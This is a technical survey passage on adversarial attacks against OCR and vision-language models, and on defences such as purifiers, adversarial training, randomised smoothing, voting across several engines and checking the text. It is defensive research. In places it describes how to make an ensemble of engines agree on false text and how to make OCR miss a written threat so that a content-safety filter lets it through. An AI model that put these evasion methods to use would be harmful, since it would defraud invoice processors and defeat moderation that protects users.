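A purifier can also be a model that has learned what clean text looks like. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the image from it. If the autoencoder was trained only on clean text, its code may have little room for a perturbation, so the reconstruction omits much of the perturbation. A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to hide the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 40 levels easily hides a perturbation of 8 levels, but it also hides print that is only 10 levels darker than the paper.

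Trained purifiers, unlike blurring, can redraw a damaged character as a different one. If a smudged "4" comes out as a clean "9", the recogniser may return "9" with high confidence, and anyone who checks the purified image will also read a "9". An operator should therefore keep the original scan. None of the OCR studies described here measured a diffusion purifier, but Kumar and colleagues tested an autoencoder system called TopoReformer.

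TopoReformer begins with a topological autoencoder. Topology studies properties, such as connectedness, that survive stretching and bending. Kumar and colleagues motivate its use with the strokes and loops of letters. But their loss treats each image in a training batch as a single point and penalises codes that don't preserve the connections between these points, so it doesn't count the holes in an "8".

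Suppose a batch has three images, and the distances between them are 2, 3 and 4. As a threshold rises from zero, the two images at distance 2 connect first, and the third joins them at 3. All three are then connected, so only the distances 2 and 3 count. If the codes for those two pairs are 2.5 and 3 apart, this part of the loss is ½(0.5² + 0²) = 0.125. A second term selects distances between the codes in the same way and compares them with the distances between the corresponding images. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of these two terms.

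The purified image then goes to a second autoencoder, the Reformer, which adjusts it to suit the classifier. The Reformer's training loss combines the pixel difference between its output and the purified image, the classifier's error on that output, and a term that keeps the codes close to a standard distribution. An auxiliary network feeds the topological code into the middle of the Reformer. At first the Reformer tended not to use this input, so the researchers froze its encoder for a warm-up period to force the training signal through the auxiliary network. They used only clean images for training and left the classifier unchanged.

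The main tests used single characters, from a collection of handwritten digits (MNIST) and one of handwritten letters (EMNIST). The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, under the stronger of two Carlini-Wagner attacks:

| Parts of TopoReformer in use | MNIST | EMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 33.85 |
| Topological autoencoder | 48.51 | 27.71 |
| Reformer added | 67.93 | 49.16 |
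| Auxiliary network added | 72.41 | 63.92 |
| Warm-up period added | 75.15 | 68.82 |

On letters, the topological autoencoder alone made the result worse. The later improvement came from parts that need the classifier's predictions and gradients for training, which a cloud service doesn't provide. A customer would have to train those parts on a surrogate model and hope that they also work with the service's hidden model.

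The PGD attack barely worked on MNIST, so it is a weak test of the defence there. Even at the larger perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 pixel levels, the classifier scored 96.62 undefended and 97.62 with TopoReformer. The attack had more effect on EMNIST, where TopoReformer raised the score from 72.66 to 83.79. TopoReformer scored higher still, at 89.51, without its auxiliary network and warm-up. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 98% for digits and 94% for letters.

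Adaptive attacks gave a very different picture:

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, defended | EMNIST, undefended | EMNIST, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOT | 3.38 | 90.73 | 1.42 | 73.28 |
| EOT and BPDA | 3.21 | 64.71 | 1.36 | 58.92 |
| BPDA | 4.44 | 15.65 | 2.03 | 12.77 |

An attacker can choose whichever method works best, so 15.65 and 12.77 are the scores that matter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their loss makes the model smooth overall but leaves small irregularities that BPDA exploits. Adding EOT made BPDA weaker, which is odd because an attacker could still use BPDA alone. The combined attack was probably poorly tuned, and its higher scores are not evidence of security.

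Kumar and colleagues also tested five word recognisers against FAWA, the watermark attack by Chen, Sun and Xu. They cut each word into characters, purified each one and rejoined them. They left out the Reformer to keep the system practical to deploy, so this version needs no access to the recogniser.

| Recogniser | Attacker's text returned, undefended | Attacker's text returned, defended | Character accuracy, undefended | Character accuracy, defended |
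|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.83% | 48.13% | 71.00% |
| Rosetta | 99.83% | 44.08% | 69.66% | 85.98% |
| STAR-Net | 98.92% | 65.17% | 74.52% | 79.81% |
| RARE | 99.92% | 87.67% | 51.25% | 65.18% |
| TRBA | 99.83% | 60.75% | 46.68% | 80.26% |

The defence helped every recogniser, but attacks still produced the attacker's chosen text on 44% to 88% of the images. Even the best character accuracy, 85.98%, would be too low for payments. If errors were independent, a recogniser with that accuracy would read all eight characters of "1,450.00" correctly only 30% of the time.

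The word test also has no control in which the researchers cut and rejoined the words without purifying them, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the perturbation at the cuts. The test's 53 classes are the upper-case letters, the lower-case letters and a blank, with no digits. Kumar and colleagues report no BPDA or EOT results for words.

### Training the model on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. Developers attack the model during training and teach it to read the attacked images correctly. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the objective is

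min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), t), subject to max |δᵢ| ≤ ε ].

The inner maximisation searches for the most harmful perturbation of each training image, usually with PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the model reads the perturbed image as the true text t. With ten PGD steps, each training update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one, so a training run that normally lasts a week would take about eleven weeks.

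*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes adversarial training and its variants as the most prominent defence against adversarial images. According to Kumar and colleagues, it usually reduces accuracy on clean images. It can also require more computation for models that output strings than for classifiers. Olivier and Raj note that strong attacks on speech recognition take much longer to compute than attacks on classifiers.

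One of Song and Shmatikov's two OCR-specific objections is that an OCR engine can return any string, so developers can't assemble a complete set of adversarial examples. This matters less for untargeted training, because the inner maximisation only has to raise the loss for the true text, which doesn't require a list of wrong strings. But PGD finds only one harmful perturbation at a time, and a model that resists that perturbation may still be vulnerable to a targeted attack in another direction.

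They also pointed out that two nearly identical images can show different words. Adversarial training assumes that every image within the perturbation budget of a training image has the same correct text. If an image of different text also falls within that budget, the model can't both read it correctly and meet the training requirement.

How serious this is depends on how the developer measures the budget. Suppose the tail that turns a full stop into a comma covers four pixels, each 230 levels darker than the paper. No perturbation with ε = 8 can add or remove it. But measured by length, the change is 230 × √4 = 460, while a perturbation that changes 12,000 pixels by 8 levels has length 876. A model trained to ignore every perturbation up to length 876 would have to ignore the difference between "1,450" and "1.450". Faint print causes the same conflict even with ε = 8. If the tail is only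 10 levels darker than the paper, an image halfway between the comma and the full stop is within 5 levels of both, so the model would have to read it as both.

The stage that finds text on the page is easier to train this way, because it only has to separate text from background. In *BusiNet*, Naparstek, Azulai and colleagues (2022) trained a small text detector for business documents on synthetic pages and on PGD perturbations limited by length. They mainly wanted the detector to cope with scanner noise absent from its training data, rather than with attackers. They reasoned that a model that withstands the worst perturbation of a given size also withstands any other of that size.

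On ordinary documents, BusiNet scored an F1 of 96.4 for scanned forms and 95.9 for receipts, compared with 97.6 and 95.3 for CRAFT. It took 4.8 seconds on one processor core, while CRAFT took 13.3. The only evidence of robustness to attack is one illustrated example, in which a conventionally trained detector fails completely and the adversarially trained one is almost unaffected. Naparstek and colleagues give no attack success rate, and they don't compare clean accuracy with and without adversarial training. A robust detector also wouldn't prevent a perturbation from changing "4" to "9" inside a correctly detected line.

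Developers can apply adversarial training to the vision encoder of a vision-language model. They train the encoder to produce nearly the same visual tokens for a clean image and its most harmful perturbed copy, and can leave the language component unchanged. This addresses the weakness that Han and colleagues exploited with their watermark, but an encoder trained to ignore faint differences may also miss small punctuation.

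*Robustness in Both Domains* argues that CLIP, a widely used pair of image and text encoders, needs robust training for its text encoder as well as its image encoder. It cites earlier work in which training on character-level changes made text models more resistant to them. Such training could help software that processes misread text, but it can't restore an amount that the OCR engine got wrong.

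A newer approach trains a model to read text that becomes clear only after the image is transformed. *ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The "student" copy received the original image. The "teacher" copy received the correct text and a version of the image that had been resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed to make the text easier to read. The student generated an answer, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. A second stage rewarded the model for locating text, transcribing it and answering questions about it. The finished model needs only the original image.

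On a benchmark of 383 images, this raised accuracy from 29.8% to 57.1%. The images contain text that people can read but models often miss, such as words formed from dots or blended into a picture. They don't contain perturbations calculated from a model's gradients, so the result doesn't directly measure robustness to PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 82.9% for text blended into AI-generated pictures, but fell from 60.0% to 57.1% for tiny text and from 45.7% to 42.9% for low-contrast text, which are more common problems on invoices.

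### Certified bounds

The defences so far have been tested against known attacks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical bound that holds for every perturbation up to a given size, including those from attacks not yet invented. The main method for large models is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common answer.

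Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that a noisy copy gives a particular answer. After a perturbation of length ℓ, that probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ℓ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer keeps its majority as long as ℓ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). If σ is 30 levels and p is 0.99, the bound covers perturbations up to a length of about 70.

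That is very little for a line of text, because a length of 70 spread evenly over 12,000 pixels changes each pixel by only about 0.6 levels. To cover a change of 8 levels in every pixel with the same p, the noise would need a standard deviation of 377, which is more than the full range from black to white. Such certificates are more useful against perturbations that change a few pixels slightly.

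Strings create another problem, because noisy copies rarely produce the same one. When Olivier and Raj ran a speech model on 100 noisy copies of a recording, they typically got 100 different transcripts. They therefore voted on individual words with ROVER, a method developed to combine the outputs of several speech recognisers. Suppose an OCR engine returns these readings:

- Tota1 due 1,450.00
- Total duo 1,450.00
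- Total due 1,950.00

No two lines match, but a vote on each word gives "Total due 1,450.00".

With 16 copies per recording and a model trained on noisy speech, this defence forced the adaptive targeted attack to use about nine times as much noise as it needed against the undefended model. The word error rate on clean speech rose from 8% to 14%. Averaging the model's raw scores across the copies worked less well than voting, and Olivier and Raj warn that a few copies with very high scores could dominate the average. OCR operators should be cautious about weighting votes by confidence for the same reason.

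The method may not work as well for images of text. Song and Shmatikov observe that developers design speech recognisers for noisy surroundings, whereas Tesseract can reject an image after a relatively small perturbation. An operator would first have to check that the OCR engine can read the noisy copies.

Olivier and Raj also proved a bound for strings. If more than half of the noisy copies have a word error rate below some value k, then more than half will still be below k after any sufficiently small perturbation. Calculating the bound with useful confidence takes thousands of runs per recording.

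*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) gives a more general method. It works for any output with a distance measure that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality (going directly from a to c is never longer than going through b). Levenshtein distance meets both conditions, so the method can in principle bound the number of edits between two OCR readings. Kumar and Goldstein tested it on face detection and image generation, among other tasks, but not on text.

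Center smoothing collects the outputs for many noisy copies and chooses the one with the smallest median distance to the others. It then generates a new set of outputs and finds a radius R around the chosen output that contains a required share of them. If the attacker's perturbation has length at most σ, the required share is about 87%, plus a small allowance for sampling error. With high probability, the central outputs for the clean and attacked images differ by at most 3R.

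The factor of three matters for amounts of money. If R is one edit, the guarantee allows three edits, and two are enough to turn "Total 1,450.00" into "Total 9,950.00". To guarantee the exact amount, R must be zero, so at least 87% of the noisy copies must give exactly the same text. That is unlikely for a whole page but may be possible for one clearly printed field. Even then, the guarantee only limits how far a perturbation can change the reading, so if the engine misreads the clean image, the certified amount may be wrong too.

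Another way to avoid the problem with strings is to certify a decision about the output. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's answers into classes, such as harmful and harmless, or into groups that share a meaning. An invoice system could treat "1450.00" and "1,450.00" as one answer and certify that amount.

*AdaptDel* (2025) randomly deletes parts of a string to certify that a text classifier's decision won't change under a limited number of edits. It doesn't bound the errors an OCR engine can make, but it could be combined with center smoothing. If center smoothing limited the OCR errors to three edits and the classifier's decision were certified for three edits, those errors couldn't change the decision. This could protect document sorting, but not the reading of an amount, where a single wrong digit matters.

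### What customers of a closed service can use

Randomised smoothing needs only a model's outputs, so in principle a customer can apply it to a closed service, but the number of calls is an obstacle. By default, center smoothing uses 10,000 noisy copies to find the central output and a million more to calculate the bound. At the old image-moderation price of $2.40 per 1,000 calls, one page would cost more than $2,400. Kumar and Goldstein used far fewer samples for face detection, but even those settings would cost at least $36 per page.

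| Defence | Can a customer use it? | Extra calls per page |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, blur, binarisation or resizing | yes, before upload | 0 |
| Autoencoder trained only on clean text | yes, before upload | 0 |
| Purifier trained with the recogniser's gradients | only by using a surrogate | 0 |
| Vote on 16 noisy copies | yes | 15 |
| Adversarial training or a robust vision encoder | no, only the provider can | 0 |
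| Certificate from center smoothing | in principle | about 15,000 to 1 million |

Voting across 16 noisy copies of a document multiplies the OCR bill by 16, so it makes most sense for high-value documents. The provider's detector for near-duplicate images might also reject the copies, because 16 slightly different versions of the same invoice look much like the start of a query-based attack. A customer who plans to use this defence should clear it with the provider first.

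For routine invoices, a customer can upload the original and one cleaned copy, and have a person check the document if the amounts differ. This adds only one OCR call and avoids relying on the cleaned image alone. It won't catch a perturbation that survives the cleaning and produces the same wrong amount both times.

Customers can also ask whether the provider has trained its model against perturbations, and up to what size. A useful answer would include results against attacks designed for that defence, and accuracy on clean documents with small or faint print.

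## Comparing several OCR engines and checking their text

A perturbation that fools one OCR engine may not fool another, so a customer can send the same page to several engines and compare the results. Software can then choose the reading that most engines produced, or pass the page to a person if the results differ. It can also check the text, for example by testing whether the lines of an invoice add up to the stated total.

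### Alignment and voting

Suppose three engines read the line "Total 1,450.00" like this:

- Engine A: T0tal 1,450.00
- Engine B: Total 1,950.00
- Engine C: Tota 1,450.00

Engine C omitted the "l", so all its later characters are one place too early. The ninth character is "4" for engine A, "9" for B and "5" for C, so a vote by position would have no winner there. The software has to align the readings before counting votes.

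To align two readings, it calculates D(i, j), the smallest number of edits that turns the first i characters of one reading into the first j characters of the other:

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + m ],

where m is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if they don't. Adding 1 to D(i−1, j) or D(i, j−1) leaves a gap in one of the readings, while the last option pairs the two characters. The final value is the Levenshtein distance, and the choices that led to it give the alignment. For engines B and C the distance is 2, from one gap for the missing "l" and one mismatch between "9" and "4".

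After alignment, the three engines agree on 11 of the 14 characters, and the majority decides the rest:

| | 2nd character | 5th character | 9th character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 0 | l | 4 |
| Engine B | o | l | 9 |
| Engine C | o | (gap) | 4 |
| Majority | o | l | 4 |

The vote returns "Total 1,450.00", although every engine made a mistake.

Aligning three readings at once takes a three-dimensional grid, which has 3,375 cells for this line but about 8 billion for a page of 2,000 characters. Software therefore usually aligns two readings and then adds the third. With cloud services, it can first match words by their bounding boxes and then align only the characters within each word. This also helps if the engines return the columns of a page in different orders.

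Voting character by character is risky for amounts because it can produce an amount that no engine read. If the readings are "1,450.00", "1,960.00" and "7,950.00", the majority at each position gives "1,950.00". A vote on the whole amount would have no winner, so a person would look at the page.

### When engines share an error

Suppose a perturbation makes each of three engines return the same wrong amount with probability 0.3, and the engines fail independently. The majority is wrong if two or three engines fail:

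3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216.

The vote therefore reduces the error rate from 30% to only 21.6%. If the engines always fail together, it stays at 30%. An alarm for any disagreement does much better when failures are independent, but is equally useless when they coincide:

| Result on attacked pages | Engines fail independently | Engines fail together |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 21.6% | 30% |
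| All three agree on the wrong amount | 2.7% | 30% |
| At least one engine disagrees | 63% | 0% |

Even partly dependent failures remove much of the benefit. If the engines fail independently under half of the perturbations and together under the other half, the majority vote is wrong on 25.8% of pages. The share of pages with a wrong amount and no alarm rises from 2.7% to about 16%.

These figures assume that all the engines make the same error. If they instead return "1,950.00", "1,480.00" and "1,450.00", no reading has a majority, but the disagreement raises an alarm. An untargeted attack is likely to produce such a result. If all 54 misreadings of a single digit in "1,450.00" were equally likely, two engines that each made one would agree in 1 of 54 cases on average. Real engines probably agree more often, because they tend to confuse the same pairs of similar shapes.

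Voting can also increase the error rate. If three engines each fail independently with probability 0.7, the majority is wrong in 78.4% of cases. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) reports this pattern for a single image classifier with random noise in its layers. Under weak attacks, combining 50 runs of the classifier gave an accuracy about 8% higher than a single run. Under strong attacks, the combination was less accurate than a single run, probably because most of the 50 runs were wrong.

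### Voting or raising an alarm

Voting takes no staff time, but it can hide an attack. If the engines fail independently, exactly one of the three is wrong on 44.1% of the attacked pages. On those pages, the vote returns the right amount, and nobody learns of the tampering unless the software records the disagreement.

Engines also disagree about clean pages, and staff have to review the resulting alarms. If 1% of clean pages raise a false alarm, a company that processes a million pages has to review 10,000 of them, which takes 500 hours at three minutes each. Suppose 100 of the million pages are attacked and 63 of those raise an alarm, as in the table. Only about one alarm in 160 comes from an attack. If an undetected attack would cost 500, each alarm prevents an average loss of about 3, which may be less than the clerk's pay for three minutes. However, the reviews also catch ordinary misreadings,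 and this may be worth more than catching the attacks.

The false-alarm rate rises with the number of fields the software compares. Suppose each engine misreads 0.5% of clean fields, independently of the others. Three engines then disagree on about 1.5% of fields. If the software compares the amount, date and account number, it wrongly flags 4.4% of clean invoices. Comparing 20 fields raises this to 26%.

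A reasonable compromise is to accept the engines' vote for ordinary text, but hold the payment whenever their readings of the amount or account number differ. An attacker could still overload the reviewers by sending many pages that the engines read differently.

### What makes two engines different

OCR products with different names may not fail independently. For example, Microsoft's Invoice model uses the company's Read model for OCR, so comparing the two mostly compares one engine with itself.

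An image that fools one OCR engine may not fool another that preprocesses images and recognises text differently. The images that Song and Shmatikov made to fool the newer Tesseract did not fool OCRopus, GOCR or the legacy Tesseract, so comparing the newer Tesseract's output with that of any of these engines would probably have raised an alarm. Song and Shmatikov didn't test such a comparison or try to fool two engines at once, which an attacker who knew about the comparison would do.

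For vision-language models, whether a perturbation carries over from one model to another depends more on the part that processes the image than on the part that writes the text. The WASP watermark, for example, carried over much better between two InternVL models than between InternVL and Qwen. Engines trained on the same data could also fail together, because they may learn to rely on the same details of common fonts. Customers can rarely check whether a closed service shares training data with another engine.

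A sensible pair might therefore be a cloud service and a local engine that binarises its images and uses an unrelated recogniser. The local engine can be too weak to replace the cloud service as long as it reads clean amounts reliably, since every mistake it makes on them is a false alarm.

### Combined defences against an attacker who knows them

Most research on ensemble defences concerns image classifiers, and its results are discouraging. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defences using full knowledge of every component.

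One of them, feature squeezing, closely resembles comparing an original scan with a cleaned copy. It runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a smoothed copy, then flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Its inventors had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks not designed to evade it. He et al. optimised the perturbation for the original and the smoothed copy together, and kept only images that were not flagged. Their attack succeeded on every image. On small photographs, the three sets of probabilities differed less for attacked images (0.168) than for clean ones (0.225).

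They also attacked an ensemble of 21 digit classifiers, one for all ten digits and 20 specialists for subsets of them. The attack again worked on every image, making every classifier that could output the attacker's digit do so. The ensemble's inventors had expected that no single perturbation could fool all the relevant specialists. The third defence combined three detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it.

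| Combined defence | Images | Perturbation length without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | small photographs | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| 21 classifiers | digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | small photographs | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The perturbation lengths are based on pixel values from 0 to 1. Against the defences, the attacker needed perturbations 1.6 to 3.4 times as long, which He and colleagues still considered small. The increase may matter more for documents, since noise is easy to see on white paper. But combining defences added little protection beyond that of the best component. For digits, defeating feature squeezing took a perturbation only 23.3% longer than defeating colour reduction alone.

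The detectors shared many weaknesses. Images made to evade one detector also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. For one pair, the rate was 96% when images made for the first detector were tested on the second, but 21% in the reverse direction, so testing only one direction can be badly misleading.

The attack on the 21 classifiers adapts easily to OCR. The attacker adds up the losses of all the engines:

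minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ L(fⱼ(x′), t′),

where fⱼ is engine j and t′ the text the attacker wants. If this succeeds, the engines agree on the false text and there is no alarm. Adding an engine adds a term to the sum, which usually means a larger perturbation.

This attack requires the gradients of every engine. Against closed services, an attacker needs a perturbation that transfers to all of them, or has to query each one separately. Keeping the choice of second engine secret makes both routes harder, but an operator shouldn't rely on secrecy alone.

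Using more varied components may help. *ATHENA* (2020) trained a separate classifier for each of many image transformations and combined their outputs, for example by majority vote. It found that two or three transformations were rarely enough to cover every kind of attack. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, state that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They gave each member of the ensemble a different task. Each class has a binary code, and each member predicts part of it. The ensemble then chooses the class whose code is closest to the combined prediction, so it can still be correct when a few bits are wrong. These ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did.

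### The dispute over "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

In a more recent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) gave one network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and took predictions from many of its layers. They combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores by layer and by class. In the released code, it then uses the third-highest score for each class, so one very confident layer can't determine the result on its own. They tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and included the AutoAttack version for models with random components.

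Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that CrossMax and the random noise had mostly hidden the gradient from the attack. They replaced CrossMax with a simple average, created perturbations against that version and transferred them to the real defence. The table shows the defended model's accuracy on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with ε = 8. From the fourth row on, each attack includes the changes in the rows above it.

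| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the averaging version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random noise (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A vote between OCR engines has no useful gradient, because a small pixel change rarely changes the outcome. An attacker can get around this by replacing the vote with the sum of the engines' losses.

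An earlier version of the evaluation reported an accuracy near zero, but it mistakenly started each round of the attack from the image produced by the previous round. After 20 rounds, a pixel could have changed by 160 levels instead of 8. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. Fort measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the defence. The two sides therefore disagree about how much protection remains, though even at 20% the model would misclassify most attacked images.

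Fort also objected that some successful perturbations change what people see. A lecture audience saw two attacked images with a short list of labels and mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model. Two images are little evidence, but the point also applies to OCR. If a perturbed "4" looks like a "9" to a clerk, the ensemble hasn't failed when its engines agree on "9".

### Other models during training, and the evidence from OCR

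Other models can also help during training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on perturbations generated from other, fixed models as well as from the classifier itself. Under the worst of a set of transferred attacks, its error rate was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary adversarial training and 44.4% without adversarial training. The error rate on clean images rose only slightly, from 19.6% to 20.2%. However, the classifier did not resist multi-step attacks that used its own gradients. An OCR provider could use this method against attackers who rely on surrogate models.

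Tramèr and colleagues also describe a 2017 competition in which the winning defence scored 95.3% on average but only 11.8% on some attacks. For payments, the worst case matters more than the average, and a defence that added random changes to the image before passing it to their model scored at least 53.6% on every submitted attack.

None of the experiments described here tested an attack on a vote among several complete OCR engines. The closest is the attack by Balkanski and colleagues on software that compares a cheque's amount in digits with its amount in words. The attack went undetected by that comparison on 17% of the cheques. In one respect this was easier than fooling two OCR engines, because the attacker could change the digits and the words separately, whereas the same pixels must fool both engines when they read the same line. The success rate against such a vote is unknown, but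 the results from classifiers suggest that an operator shouldn't assume it is low.

### Correcting the text

Post-correction aims to repair errors in text after OCR. Much of it was developed for old books and newspapers. *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches* (Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues, 2021) notes that OCR is much less accurate on historical material than on modern text. The simplest method replaces a word that isn't in the dictionary with a similar one that is, so "Tota1" becomes "Total".

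Imam, Vasilakis and Kolovos (2022), in *OCR post-correction for detecting adversarial text images*, applied the idea to spam and abuse on social networks. Their algorithm made three OCR models at least 10% more robust to adversarial text images and corrected the text better than five spellcheckers. In a separate test, 91% of participants could still read the images correctly.

These images differ from most of the attacks described so far. *Synthetic datasets of adversarial images* (Imam, 2021) describes a dataset of common spam, toxic and offensive words that were altered before a program turned them into images. An example would be "fr3e" for "free". The OCR engine may read "fr3e" perfectly, and the correction then recovers the word the sender meant. With a pixel perturbation, the page shows "free" and the engine misreads it. The 10% improvement is therefore encouraging for spam filters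 but is little evidence that correction would help with altered invoices. Kumar and colleagues also warn that existing defences, including post-correction, often remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

Spelling correction can also introduce errors into a correct reading. In an example from PyImageSearch's *using spellchecking to improve tesseract ocr accuracy* (2021), the image contains the deliberate misspellings "yu", "spel" and "corrctly". Tesseract read them as printed, but the spellchecker changed them to "you", "spell" and "correctly", so the text no longer matched the image. On an invoice, the same process could change a supplier's name from "Smyth" to "Smith".

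A language model can make this error harder to notice, because it chooses a replacement that suits the context. Suppose a supplier has charged 1,450.00 every month and now correctly charges 1,950.00. A correction program multiplies how well each amount fits the image by how plausible it is:

| Amount | Fit to the image | Plausibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,950.00 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
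| 1,450.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.049 |

The program replaces the correct amount with last month's, even though the image clearly matches the new one better. Nobody attacked the page, and the result looks normal.

In *A Tool for Facilitating OCR Postediting in Historical Documents*, Poncelas, Aboomar and colleagues (2020) used a language model to choose replacements for words outside a fixed vocabulary. They call their tool "sometimes unreliable" and let a person intervene. In *Unsupervised Multi-View Post-OCR Error Correction With Language Models*, Gupta, Del Corro and colleagues (2021) studied whether a language model could reconcile several OCR readings of the same document, for uses where free text generation would be too risky. Limiting the model to readings that at least one engine returned would prevent it from inventing an amount, although it could still choose the wrong one. For amounts,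 names and account numbers, the safest use of a language model is to flag suspicious readings without changing the text.

### Can a language check find an altered number?

A language model can score a text t₁, …, tₙ by how predictable each token is:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A low score suggests that something is wrong. This works for gibberish, but "Total 1,950.00" is about as predictable as "Total 1,450.00". Song and Shmatikov argue that altered numbers and dates are therefore difficult to detect with language processing. Their own examples mostly support them:

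| Printed text | Tesseract's reading | What a check could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, May 19 | Thursday, May 21 | nothing: the weekday is right, and the writer is in town from May 19 to 21 |
| 5 minutes | 50 minutes | a long visit just "to say hello" |
| Terry | Jerry | a different name from the sender's, if the software knows it |
| increase | decrease | other countries will "also" increase their forces |

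In 2018, Song and Shmatikov knew of no automated system that could judge whether OCR output made sense, and they expected any such system to raise many false alarms. Language models have improved since then and might now detect the contradiction in the last row, but they still have no basis for choosing between May 19 and May 21.

An attacker can run the same check before sending the document. Song and Shmatikov suggest that attackers use a language model to discard unlikely changes, such as turning "fired the barn" into "hired the barn". The customer's check is most likely to accept the texts that remain.

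### Sums, check digits and outside records

The claim is much weaker for numbers that have to agree with other numbers. Suppose an invoice lists one item at 1,050.00 and four hours of work at 100.00 each, for a total of 1,450.00. If the engine reads the total as "1,950.00", it no longer matches the sum of the lines, and the software can flag the mismatch without analysing the image.

To get past the check, the attacker also has to change 400.00 to 900.00. If the software multiplies hours by price as well, the attacker has to change "4" hours to "9". If each of the three changes had an independent 30% chance of success, all three would succeed only 2.7% of the time. An attacker with a copy of the engine can optimise all three together and may do better, though Pintore and colleagues found that controlling several answers at once was much harder than controlling one.

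Checking sums doesn't catch errors in dates or names, and many invoices contain only a total. Rounding can cause a difference of a penny or two, so the software needs a small tolerance. An ordinary misreading of any line or a supplier's own arithmetic mistake also causes an alarm.

Check digits help software detect errors in reference numbers and account numbers. International bank account numbers (IBANs) use a rule based on division by 97. Under this rule, the reference number 7314 can be given the check digits 78, because 731478 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. If an engine reads the "4" before the check digits as a "9", it returns 731978, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the software can detect the error. The rule catches every error in a single digit, because such an error changes the number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which 97 never divides. A random wrong number has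 about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

But the check-digit rule is public, and an attacker's own bank account number has valid check digits. A perturbation that makes the engine return that number would pass the check, although the attacker would have to change many characters at once, which is hard.

The customer can close this gap by comparing the account number with the one already on file for the supplier, and the total with the purchase order. A perturbation can't alter either record, since neither comes from the page. Checking the purchase order also catches a false total printed by the supplier, which every OCR engine would read correctly.

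## Content-safety filters that depend on OCR

A content-safety filter can't check the OCR output against a separate record, as an invoice system can when it compares a total with a purchase order, because nobody knows in advance what text a stranger's image should contain. If the OCR engine misses a sentence, the filter often has no other way to find it.

### From the image to the decision

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a garden with a threat printed across it. The platform sends the file to an OCR engine, which returns the text. A text policy model, a classifier trained to recognise writing that breaks a content policy, then scores the text for each category, such as 0.93 for threats. If the threshold is 0.8, the platform blocks the image or sends it to a human reviewer.

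A second model usually judges the image directly from its pixels. It would probably give the garden a low score for violence, but it can catch a violent photograph with no words. Jia and colleagues describe a filter of this kind for sexual images that advertise web addresses. It rejects a post if OCR finds a suspicious address or the image model finds sexual content.

Some services check an image and the text inside it in one call. Microsoft's multimodal moderation API takes an image, optional accompanying text and a setting that turns on OCR. It returns severity levels for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but the sample response contains no transcription. A customer who receives a 0 for hate can't tell whether the service read harmless words, misread hateful ones or found no text.

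The service also reads at most 1,000 characters from an image, so half the text on a 2,000-character page goes unchecked even without an attack. It analyses only the first frame of an animated image. Customers can close these gaps by running their own OCR to count the characters, splitting long pages into overlapping pieces and submitting several frames of an animation.

### When the transcription is empty

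A company that gets no text from an invoice knows something is wrong. An empty OCR result doesn't alert a moderation system in the same way, because many photographs contain no writing. If a perturbation stops the OCR engine from detecting a written threat, the text policy model receives an empty string, as it would for a photograph without text, and lets the image through.

Substitutions are less useful than omissions for evading the filter. If the OCR engine returns "I will hurt yov", the policy model may still detect the threat. An attacker who relies on substitution has to make the engine return something harmless, whereas one who relies on omission only has to make it miss the text.

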